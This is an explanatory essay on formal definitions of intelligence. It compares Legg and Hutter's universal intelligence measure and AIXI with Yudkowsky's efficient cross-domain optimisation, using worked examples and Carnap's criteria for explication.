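# Intelligence as cross-domain optimisation: the Legg-Hutter and Yudkowsky definitions, and what they say about world models, bodies and social learning

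## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence without agreeing on one. Two of the best known in artificial intelligence research are based on what an agent achieves. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, defines it as efficient cross-domain optimisation, or roughly how well an agent steers events towards what it prefers, across many kinds of problem, relative to the resources it uses. The two definitions are closely related, and MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) calls Legg and Hutter's version "optimization power".

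Legg and Hutter arrived at their definition by comparing ten that psychologists had given. These treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with something outside himself, and tie it to success at some goal without specifying which. The definitions' stress on learning implies that the individual does not fully know his surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter put these ideas into one sentence and then into a formula, universal intelligence (Υ), which adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

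The objection to scoring intelligence by results is that the score doesn't show where the achievement came from. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, raised this objection in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. A summary of his argument, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes the brain as "one piece in a broader system" that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Yudkowsky replied to him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). An online essay, *Limits to Learning*, makes a similar complaint that psychology and AI research both treat intelligence as inherent in an individual, which leads people to look for the source of Einstein's brilliance in slices of his brain.

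The same disagreement, over whether to judge a system by what it does or by how it does it, appears in arguments about present AI systems. In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that some artificial systems, judged from their behaviour, are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The philosophy site Daily Nous covered the argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the known mechanism by which a language model generates text is enough to explain its behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding or intelligence.

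### The basic terms

An agent is anything that receives perceptions and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with, including other agents. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a repeated coin game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle a player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise.

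The player is the agent. The coins, and whoever tosses them and pays out, are the environment. After each guess the environment returns an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (a dollar or nothing). A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from its history. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and with fair coins no other does better, because one head comes up half the time while none and two come up a quarter of the time each. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up on 64% of tosses and one head on 32%, so a player who always guesses one wins half as much as he would by always guessing two. A better policy is to keep count and change the guess when the coins look biased enough.

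A player who keeps count has an estimate of the bias in his head, which he can use to predict what each guess is likely to win. This estimate is a world model, meaning information inside an agent that the agent can use to predict the results of its actions. If a newcomer copies the guesses of a woman who has been counting for an hour, he wins at her rate from his first toss without working out anything about the coins. This is social learning, which means learning from what other agents do, say or make.

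Legg and Hutter use reward to represent goals because many agents lack the language needed to understand an explanation of a goal. Dog trainers solve the same problem with treats. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats, but the trainer can give them for almost any trick. Legg and Hutter's agent likewise seeks only reward, and the environment determines what earns it. They leave the agent's inner workings entirely open, so it could be an algorithm or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

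A definition can score agents by results without counting every lucky win as intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" of each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is answering "Yes" every time. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. The intelligent action is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, which is why Legg and Hutter average over many environments instead of judging by one.

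### Definitions and tests

Nobody can run Υ as a test, because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object, and no program can compute it for every object. Legg and Hutter accept this and defend their definition by a comparison with randomness.

Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity, meaning that it can't be compressed significantly. No one can check for every possible regularity, so people test for many, and a sequence may pass every test yet follow a deeper pattern that the tests don't detect. The digits of π, for example, pass the usual statistical tests, but a short program can generate them. If we defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed, and it would be random by definition. Legg and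 Hutter conclude that we should define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible and then work on better tests.

Intelligence tests can be gamed in the same way. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This works tolerably well for people, since no person is just a set of routines for answering IQ questions, but a computer can be. Legg and Hutter describe a machine with separate algorithms for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, which might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Failures can mislead too, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, because even a very capable system may fail at something that looks obvious. Such an error alone does not show that the system lacks general intelligence.

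So a program that does very well on a benchmark but badly outside it is evidence against the benchmark. A counterexample to the definition would be an agent that scores high across the whole range of environments but that we would still hesitate to call intelligent, or one that scores low but that we would call intelligent.

Defining intelligence this way has the drawback of not providing a good test for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wants a definition that researchers can use to measure progress. He argues that without an explicit definition they fall back on implicit ones, and gives the field's long fascination with beating humans at board games and video games as an example. Legg and Hutter would agree that better tests are needed, but not that the lack of one is a fault in the definition.

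### Carnap's four standards

Both sides are attempting what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), called explication, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one. Because the old concept is vague, no exact concept can match it perfectly. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the replacement is correct, but one can ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival.

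The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the easy example of the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets. No observation could have shown it to be false, but the astronomers could have chosen a worse definition, such as one that excluded Jupiter.

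Carnap judged replacements for inexact concepts by similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) used these standards to compare definitions of AI, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) applied them to six definitions of intelligence.

Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as one's time over 100 metres, which fails this requirement because it has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word, even though it is simple, exact and easy to measure. But Carnap allowed considerable differences between the old and new concepts. For example, zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them.

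An exact definition needs clear rules for using the word. Chen faults a dictionary definition that relies on the ability to "understand and learn well", because "understand" is about as vague as "intelligence". Comparing people with machines is also difficult because a word may change its meaning between them. For example, one can add memory to a computer, but not to a person in the same sense.

Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helps to state general laws, or theorems if the concept is a logical one. Temperature is an example. People went from "warm" to "warmer" to a number of degrees, and that number turned out to appear in many laws of physics. Not every numerical concept is fruitful, though. Carnap noted that psychologists had defined some quantities by exact tests and later discarded them because they never found the laws they had hoped for. Chen looks for two signs of fruitfulness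 that a researcher can check now: whether anyone can test the definition at a reasonable cost, and whether test results match performance outside the test.

Simplicity matters least, and is mostly used to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other three. All four are matters of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, and they conflict with each other. The closer a definition stays to ordinary speech, the harder it is to make exact.

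Chen rates Legg and Hutter's definition high on simplicity and low on similarity. Chen argues that it is too broad because it counts as intelligent both tardigrades, which survive freezing and high pressure, and viruses that infect several host species. I think the first half of this argument reads the definition too broadly.

Chen classifies the definition as "environmental adaptation", and the objection applies better to adaptation than to Υ. A tardigrade withstands several hardships in pursuit of one goal, and would do poorly at the coin game. Legg and Hutter themselves reject survival as a measure of intelligence because it might make bacteria the most intelligent life on Earth. Chen also objects that the definition does not specify how an agent represents the future. That is true, but how much it matters depends on the kind of omission.

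Peter Strawson raised a more general worry about Carnap's method, that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact scientific one is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many of the original problems came from imprecise language and disappear when the language is made precise. Critics of Legg and Hutter are in effect repeating Strawson's objection when they say that they asked what makes someone intelligent and got a measure of performance.

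### Three meanings of "omits"

Critics say that these definitions omit some X, where X is world models, the body or culture. The claim that X is missing can be read in three ways, and evidence for one reading may be evidence against another.

The complaint that a definition leaves out X can mean that the definition does not name X, though high scores may require it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their definition does not name reasoning, planning and learning from experience, which a statement by 52 experts lists. They treat intelligence as the effect of these capacities, and reply that their definition includes them implicitly, because an agent without them would succeed in fewer environments. Chen's point about the future is a complaint of this kind. Υ has no term for planning, but it adds up reward over the agent's whole future, so an agent that never looks ahead scores lower wherever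 giving up a little reward now would bring more later. If no agent can score high without X, the complaint is only that the definition picks out intelligent agents without explaining how they succeed.

Or it can mean that the score does not reflect X, so two agents can differ in X and score the same. With fair coins, the player who counts and the player who always says "one" win equally often. Such a pair is much harder to find over all computable environments, but the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that finds each of its answers in a gigantic look-up table. Nobody could build this machine, but it is logically possible. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results. They treat understanding the same way. If it affects performance in some well-defined situation, Υ reflects it; otherwise it is irrelevant to their purpose. The reply is consistent,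 but it makes their definition less similar, in Carnap's sense, to the ordinary concept of intelligence, since many people would be reluctant to call a look-up table intelligent.

The remaining meaning is that the agent gets the credit for what X supplied. Chen imagines a man sitting inside a robot of superhuman strength, speed and precision. The robot lets him solve problems he couldn't solve without it, but it doesn't make him any cleverer. Chollet makes a similar point about software. Developers can "buy" as much skill for a system as they like if they can give it unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. When a person plays chess well, we infer a general ability to learn because they had to learn the game, but a chess program's skill may come from the intelligence of its programmers. On Yudkowsky's side, *playing taboo with intelligence* recognises the same problem and gives it as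 the reason for dividing by resources: a gift of ten billion dollars increases a person's ability to achieve goals without making him more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter have a partial answer, since they count culture as part of the agent's environment. Any player can watch the woman at the coin table, and seeing that she is worth copying takes some skill. But this covers only what the agent learns after the game begins. A player who arrives with her notes scores the same as if he had always known the bias, because Υ depends only on the agent's policy, not on how the agent acquired it.

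A proof that every high-scoring agent must have a world model would support the charge that the definition doesn't name world models, but it would refute the charge that the score fails to reflect them. An experiment in which people do far worse when cut off from what others know shows that scores depend on culture, and is relevant instead to the question of who deserves the credit. The following sections ask which of these charges each theorem, test, experiment and historical case supports.

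## How Legg and Hutter built their formula

Legg and Hutter first presented their definition in a two-page paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). The 2007 journal version is 54 pages long because they believed that anyone who proposes an equation for intelligence must also show that it describes intelligence. They condensed what experts had written on the subject into one sentence, then replaced the sentence piece by piece with mathematics. Most of their critics object to the same step in this process.

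### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions vary a good deal. The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems, Lewis Terman defined it as abstract thinking, and the AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that it "means getting better over time".

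The ten psychologists' definitions all involve an individual agent, an environment and success at some goal, and these features nevertheless recur in the larger collection. Legg and Hutter also found that many definitions refer to how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments, which is why their own definition covers a wide range of environments.

Legg and Hutter's definition includes the word "goal", which their colleagues favour, and leaves out "learning", which dictionaries favour, so it is not a simple average of the definitions they collected. Nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers use "goal", counting Legg and Hutter's own. None of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups uses it, but twelve of them mention learning. Legg and Hutter regard learning as implicit, as they do reasoning and planning. That may well be right, but it is a claim about agents that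 the collected definitions can't establish.

Legg and Hutter also left mental abilities out of their definition because these are harder to define precisely than success. They argue that anyone who adopts a definition like Terman's must next define abstract thinking, and that definitions based on imagination or consciousness have the same problem.

### Agent, environment and history

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r* from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action *a*. After two cycles the history is o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂.

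The agent's policy, written π, takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, written μ, takes the history and gives a probability for each observation and reward that could follow. In the coin game with fair coins, if the player has just guessed one head, μ gives probability ½ to "one head, reward 1". If he has guessed two heads, it gives probability ¼ to "two heads, reward 1". If a player always guesses one head, his π gives that guess probability 1 whatever the history.

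π takes the whole history as input, so it already includes any learning the agent will do, and Legg and Hutter need no separate symbol for learning. For example, the woman who counts heads and changes her guess when the coins look biased is following a single fixed rule.

Legg and Hutter's formula needs no separate term for goals because the environment determines what earns reward. Changing the payouts in a coin-guessing game creates a different environment, so testing an agent in many environments also tests it on many goals. Legg and Hutter concede that this is artificial, since the pain of touching a hot stove arises inside the person rather than in the environment. But an agent with full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would add a third part, a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the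 agent accordingly. They include this system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

A critic might add that an agent that cannot choose its goals is only a powerful optimiser. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) replies that people may have less choice than they think. Someone who decides to become a rock star may be serving a biological drive for status that they did not choose. Legg calls this idea controversial and does not defend it.

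### Reward now or later

An agent's success in one environment should be the reward it collects there, but which of two agents collects more can depend on how long they run. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000.

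The usual remedy is to discount the future by multiplying a reward *i* cycles away by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 when it is ten cycles away and as 0.004 when it is a hundred cycles away. An agent using this discount looks about 20 cycles ahead. But any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single measure of intelligence, and each value of γ would produce a different one.

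Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which lets them add up the rewards without any discount. The agent's value in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward there, which always lies between 0 and 1. Legg points out that since the collection contains all such environments, including those that give rewards early and those that give them late, it covers every possible preference between the near and the distant future.

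This choice also brings speed of learning into the score. The psychologist H. Woodrow had defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which led Legg and Hutter to ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but makes mistakes that an adult knows how to avoid. They concluded that intelligence is learning as quickly as the problem allows. In their view, doing a difficult task at once is a matter of experience, and managing it eventually may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might be enough.

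One of their examples shows how the bound on reward has this effect. An environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle *k* whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. Only about a thousandth of the available reward remains after the tenth cycle, so an agent that needs twenty cycles to notice the pattern gains almost nothing by noticing it. Other environments spread the reward over more cycles, but the total is always finite, so a slow enough learner still misses most of what it could have gained by learning. Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how efficiently an agent uses computing power, but they observe that Υ favours agents that are "data efficient".

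### Which environments, and how much each counts

Legg and Hutter include only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can work out. They leave out the uncountably many others that could be defined mathematically because most of these have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests. Most would also have little structure for an agent to learn.

This still leaves infinitely many environments, with no limit on how complicated they can be. They can also involve chance: a very short program can compute that each toss of a coin has probability ½, even though no program can generate a typical infinite record of tosses. Legg and Hutter know of no law of physics, including quantum theory, that falls outside this class. They expect that even if someone discovered one, an agent able to handle a wide range of computable environments would most likely still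 do well.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter think this is also why the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume equal weights, don't apply. They take their weights from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

IQ tests rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone assumes that the *k*th number is 2*k* and answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Only 10 is marked correct, although both answers fit the data. An agent in an unfamiliar environment is in the same position, because many programs could have produced the history it has seen. If simple environments count for more, an agent that favours simple explanations will do better on average.

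The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on one chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while the record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every additional bit of complexity halves the weight. This weight equals the chance of producing a given program of length K(μ) by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and half that for an 11-bit program.

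A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one full of intricate relationships that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns which hypotheses are likely, not which problems are hard. In his thesis, Legg grants that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution "may have some merit". Υ gives less weight to more complex environments, whereas a teacher usually gives more marks for the complicated questions at the end of an exam.

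### The formula and a worked example

All the parts are now in place:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)**

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Σ means that the products of reward and weight are added up over every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

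Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 6 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 0.6 |
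| **Υ** | | | **0.016** | **0.234** |

The specialist scores 1/64 × 1, or 0.016. The generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64), or 0.234, which is fifteen times as high even though the specialist does better in C.

But a different specialist, which earns the full reward in A and nothing anywhere else, scores 0.25 and beats the generalist. With these weights, mastering the simplest environment is worth more than being fairly good at everything. The real sum includes infinitely many other environments in which the generalist could catch up, but it still gives simpler environments more weight.

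Legg shows that Υ equals the agent's expected reward in a single combined environment, the universal mixture. This amounts to putting the agent in an environment drawn at random, with simpler ones more likely, without telling it which one it is in. The weights add up to at most 1, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) requires of any such mixture, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

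### From a random agent to Deep Blue

Legg and Hutter rank several simple agents to check that the formula orders them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, except for agents that try to fail. It still scores above zero because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one can choose the weights symmetrically so that random behaviour scores exactly ½. An agent's score therefore means little except in comparison with another agent's.

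Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a specialist like the one in the worked example, but on a much larger scale. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add only about 10^(−301) to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had done a lot of work.

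Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning agent. This agent keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It could never play good chess, but it picks up simple regularities in many environments where Deep Blue picks up none. Nobody can compute either agent's score, so the ranking rests on this reasoning rather than measurement.

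The basic learner fails in the environment that rewards alternating, because its table does not record its own previous action. An agent whose table goes back two steps succeeds there. It still fails on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward in each cycle, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down in the next cycle and collects a larger reward. An agent that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb. Under Legg and Hutter's reward schedule, resting forever earns 1/16 in total and climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3. So memory and foresight can both raise an agent's score, although neither appears in the formula.

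Legg and Hutter conclude that each of these agents has a higher Υ than the one before, but their argument doesn't account for slower learning. A table that goes back further has many more entries to fill before its statistics are useful, so the agent learns more slowly and loses reward. Legg and Hutter do say that, for more complex agents, it is usually difficult to establish which has the higher Υ.

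In his thesis, Legg describes a more awkward case, an agent that can learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… but nothing else. These environments have very short programs, so the agent outscores Deep Blue. Legg calls this "counter intuitive" and accepts that Υ puts a strong emphasis on simple problems. He argues that such cases arise only with artificial constructions like chess computers, since any person who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. He even took the result as a fair comment on AI research as it stood in 2008, which by this measure had gone backwards when it turned from general but weak programs to powerful but narrow ones.

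### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is an ideal agent that Hutter defined before he and Legg wrote down Υ. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as in Υ. As it acts and observes, it drops the hypotheses that contradict what it has seen. Before each action it considers every possible future, works out how likely each is under the remaining hypotheses, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life.

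Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified version in one line. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the action

**aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))**

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program *q* that reproduces the history so far and then continues into one particular future, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The square brackets contain the reward that future would bring from now until the final cycle *m*. The alternating "max" and "Σ" represent planning, in which the agent picks its best action, averages over what the environment might return, and repeats this until cycle *m*.

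In the world of three environments, AIXI would first give A, B and C probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%. If its first observation could not have come from A, and B and C were equally likely to produce it, the probabilities of B and C would rise to 89% and 11%. AIXI would then act mainly as if it were in B. If it were really in C, it could waste some cycles while the specialist collected the full reward from the start. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, states that although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, no other agent has a higher expected reward over all of them with these weights.

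Legg and Hutter explain that Υ grew out of an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score on Υ does not confirm the definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls the result "not surprising" for a similar reason, since AIXI maximises reward in the universal mixture and Υ is that reward. AIXI originally discounted future rewards, and Legg had to remove the discounting to make it score the true maximum. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI and Υ must also use the same reference machine.

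The better evidence is that agents of this type eventually learn to act optimally in many standard classes of problem, including classification and repeated games against a fixed kind of opponent. Legg warns that these results describe only the long run and don't show how quickly the agent learns.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its choices exactly. Approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues add that the computing power brute-force versions need grows very rapidly with each further step in intelligence. They value AIXI mainly as an upper limit, and compare it to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern engine.

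### Creativity and other abilities

Legg and Hutter count every other mental quality, like understanding, only so far as it changes performance. They expect creativity to count, because it should help an agent adapt to challenging environments, and they think emotions and free will might too. Consciousness would be irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines if it had no measurable effect, though they don't deny that it exists.

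Hutter went through a long list of familiar abilities and considered whether AIXI, the agent with the maximal score, would have them. Planning is in AIXI's equation, and so is memory, since AIXI keeps its entire history. Deductive logic is not in the equation, but Hutter hopes someone will show that AIXI learns to reason logically when this brings reward. He expects AIXI to be highly creative, because creative people are often more successful, but says nobody has yet proved that it would be. He acknowledges that most of the claims on his list are still unproved. Legg and Hutter describe these abilities as implicit in their definition, but mathematics supports only some of them, and the rest are reasonable expectations.

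Another objection is that someone can be intelligent while achieving nothing. Legg's examples are a person thinking about a problem in a dark room and the physicist Stephen Hawking disconnected from his wheelchair and talking computer. He answers that we always assume a suitable test. A blind person needs an oral exam, and a bored child may need a bribe. We should call an agent unintelligent only if no reasonable arrangement brings out intelligent behaviour.

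This seems a sensible way to treat Hawking, but it makes the formula less complete than it looks. Υ applies to a policy with a given set of observations and actions, so anyone scoring a person must first decide how to connect that person to the test.

### Knowledge and culture

In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They agree that an agent may need to know a great deal to do well in some environments, but they think knowledge counts only if the agent can use it, and regard information that serves no purpose as merely data.

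Legg and Hutter place culture in the agent's environment in a single sentence, while discussing the psychologist Anne Anastasi. She described intelligence as the abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture", and they like this definition because it specifies success without listing the abilities. On their view, teachers and books are things an agent encounters in its environment and may or may not learn from.

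Hutter imagines putting AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, into a humanoid robot and releasing it into society. It would arrive with essentially no knowledge of our world and would need a teacher, or it "would simply run out of battery". Its score reflects how well it would use teaching, averaged over all environments, and not how well it would manage in our world without any.

Knowledge an agent has before the first cycle is harder to fit in, as with the player who arrives at the coin table with the woman's notes. Because each environment is weighted, knowing everything about one can raise the score by at most that environment's weight, which is 1/64 for C in the worked example. A programmer therefore can't give a machine a high Υ by teaching it chess, but he could raise its score by building in the answers to many simple environments.

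Genewein and colleagues allow for this when they compare AIXI with present systems. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they think it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method together, not with the finished model. They say a comparison with the finished model should first give AIXI the same training data.

They have to be just as careful with people. Education, textbooks and technology make humans more capable, so "human level" changes with them. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, the report requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. This test compares groups at particular tasks and doesn't calculate Υ, but it shows that even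 Legg and Hutter cannot state a human standard without saying what the humans have inherited.

### How intelligent is a human?

Nobody knows how well people would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect that a person would find and exploit the pattern in an extremely simple environment, but they are much less sure about complex ones, because a large part of the human brain is specialised for the kind of information that human senses provide. Most computable environments do not resemble a landscape or a conversation. They suggest that people's universal intelligence may not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and that only experiments could show whether this is true.

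This admission is a problem for anyone who wants the definition to match ordinary usage, since people are the standard example of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could count only tasks of "current and future human interest", or give such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI, and they describe their own use of the score as "not literal". Restricting the tasks would presumably improve people's ranking, but somebody would have to decide which tasks are of human interest. Legg and Hutter had based their weights on computation so that no culture or species would make that choice.

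## Optimisation power divided by resources

Legg and Hutter began with a vast collection of environments. Yudkowsky began instead with a single outcome and an agent with its own preferences, and asked how likely it was that chance would produce an outcome that good by the agent's preferences. He then also required the agent to succeed in many domains while using few resources.

### Success measured in bits

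Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from two things. One is the agent's preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes. The other is a measure over outcomes, which determines what share of the possibilities any group of outcomes makes up. If the number of outcomes is finite, one can simply count them. Then

**optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)**

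Suppose a panel has ten switches, and so 1,024 possible settings, which its owner ranks by preference. She finds a setting that only three others equal or beat. Counting her own, 4 of the 1,024 settings are at least as good as the one she found, which is 1 in 256, or 2^(−8), so her optimisation power is 8 bits. Someone flipping the switches at random would do as well once in 256 attempts on average. Reaching the best setting would take 10 bits of optimisation power, because each additional bit halves the size of the target.

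Yudkowsky takes logarithms because the shares are often tiny. For example, it would take far more than a trillion shuffles of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Low scores mean little, however, because a person who sets the switches at random still averages about 1.4 bits. Some outcome always occurs, and half the time it is in the better half.

Agents can be compared by the rarity of the outcomes they achieve, but not by their average utility, utility being a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) explains that adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so a utility of 50 for one agent can't be compared with a utility of 20 for another. Legg and Hutter don't face this problem because their environments reward every agent on the same scale.

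### Many domains and limited resources

Yudkowsky (2013) specifies cross-domain optimisation because a system can have optimisation power in only one domain. Deep Blue had a great deal of it on a chessboard and none anywhere else. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, with a human engineer who looks at both and designs a dam with a honeycomb structure.

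Yudkowsky did not say how to combine the bits from different domains into one score. He accepted that no mind could do well in every possible universe, since most of them have no pattern to exploit. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* suggests in a footnote averaging over a standard set of preferences and environments, weighted by what people care about. Science would count for more than abstract painting, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole. The result would closely resemble Υ, except that people would choose the weights, something Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

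Yudkowsky's definition includes the word "efficient" because of natural selection. Natural selection works across domains, since it produced bees, beavers and human engineers, but it tests each design by letting organisms live or die. Yudkowsky estimates that it has used 3.85 billion years and about 10^44 experiments, and argues that human engineers with the same resources would make products far superior to anything in biology. Under a definition that ignored resources, evolution could rank above the engineers.

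The person who receives ten billion dollars poses the same problem, since he achieves more only by spending more. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem as soon as Yudkowsky published his measure, pointing out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered the next day by proposing to divide optimisation power by the resources used.

The complaint comes up again in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). Patel, a podcaster, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, and was told that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He concluded that political power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, rather than from clever scheming. Dividing by resources answers the objection only if the obedience of millions counts as a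 resource, and nobody has said how to measure how much of it Stalin used.

Later writers at Yudkowsky's institute kept his definition but varied the wording. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of "efficient cross-domain optimization of the world according to the agent's preferences". In a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser put it as "optimization power divided by resources used". Yudkowsky returned that year to the three-word version, "efficient cross-domain optimization".

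The phrase about preferences doesn't change the calculation, because optimisation power already requires a preference ordering. But it marks a difference from Υ that MIRI did not address when it called Legg and Hutter's concept "optimization power". Yudkowsky's agent has its own goals instead of taking them from the environment, so an observer has to infer those goals.

Yudkowsky also became more modest about the definition. In 2008 he called it the necessary and sufficient meaning of "intelligence". In his 2013 report he described it as something he had invented for other purposes, and warned that the narrowness of the target an agent hits doesn't correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe.

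### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter had considered several definitions that mention limited resources, and called the addition "superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

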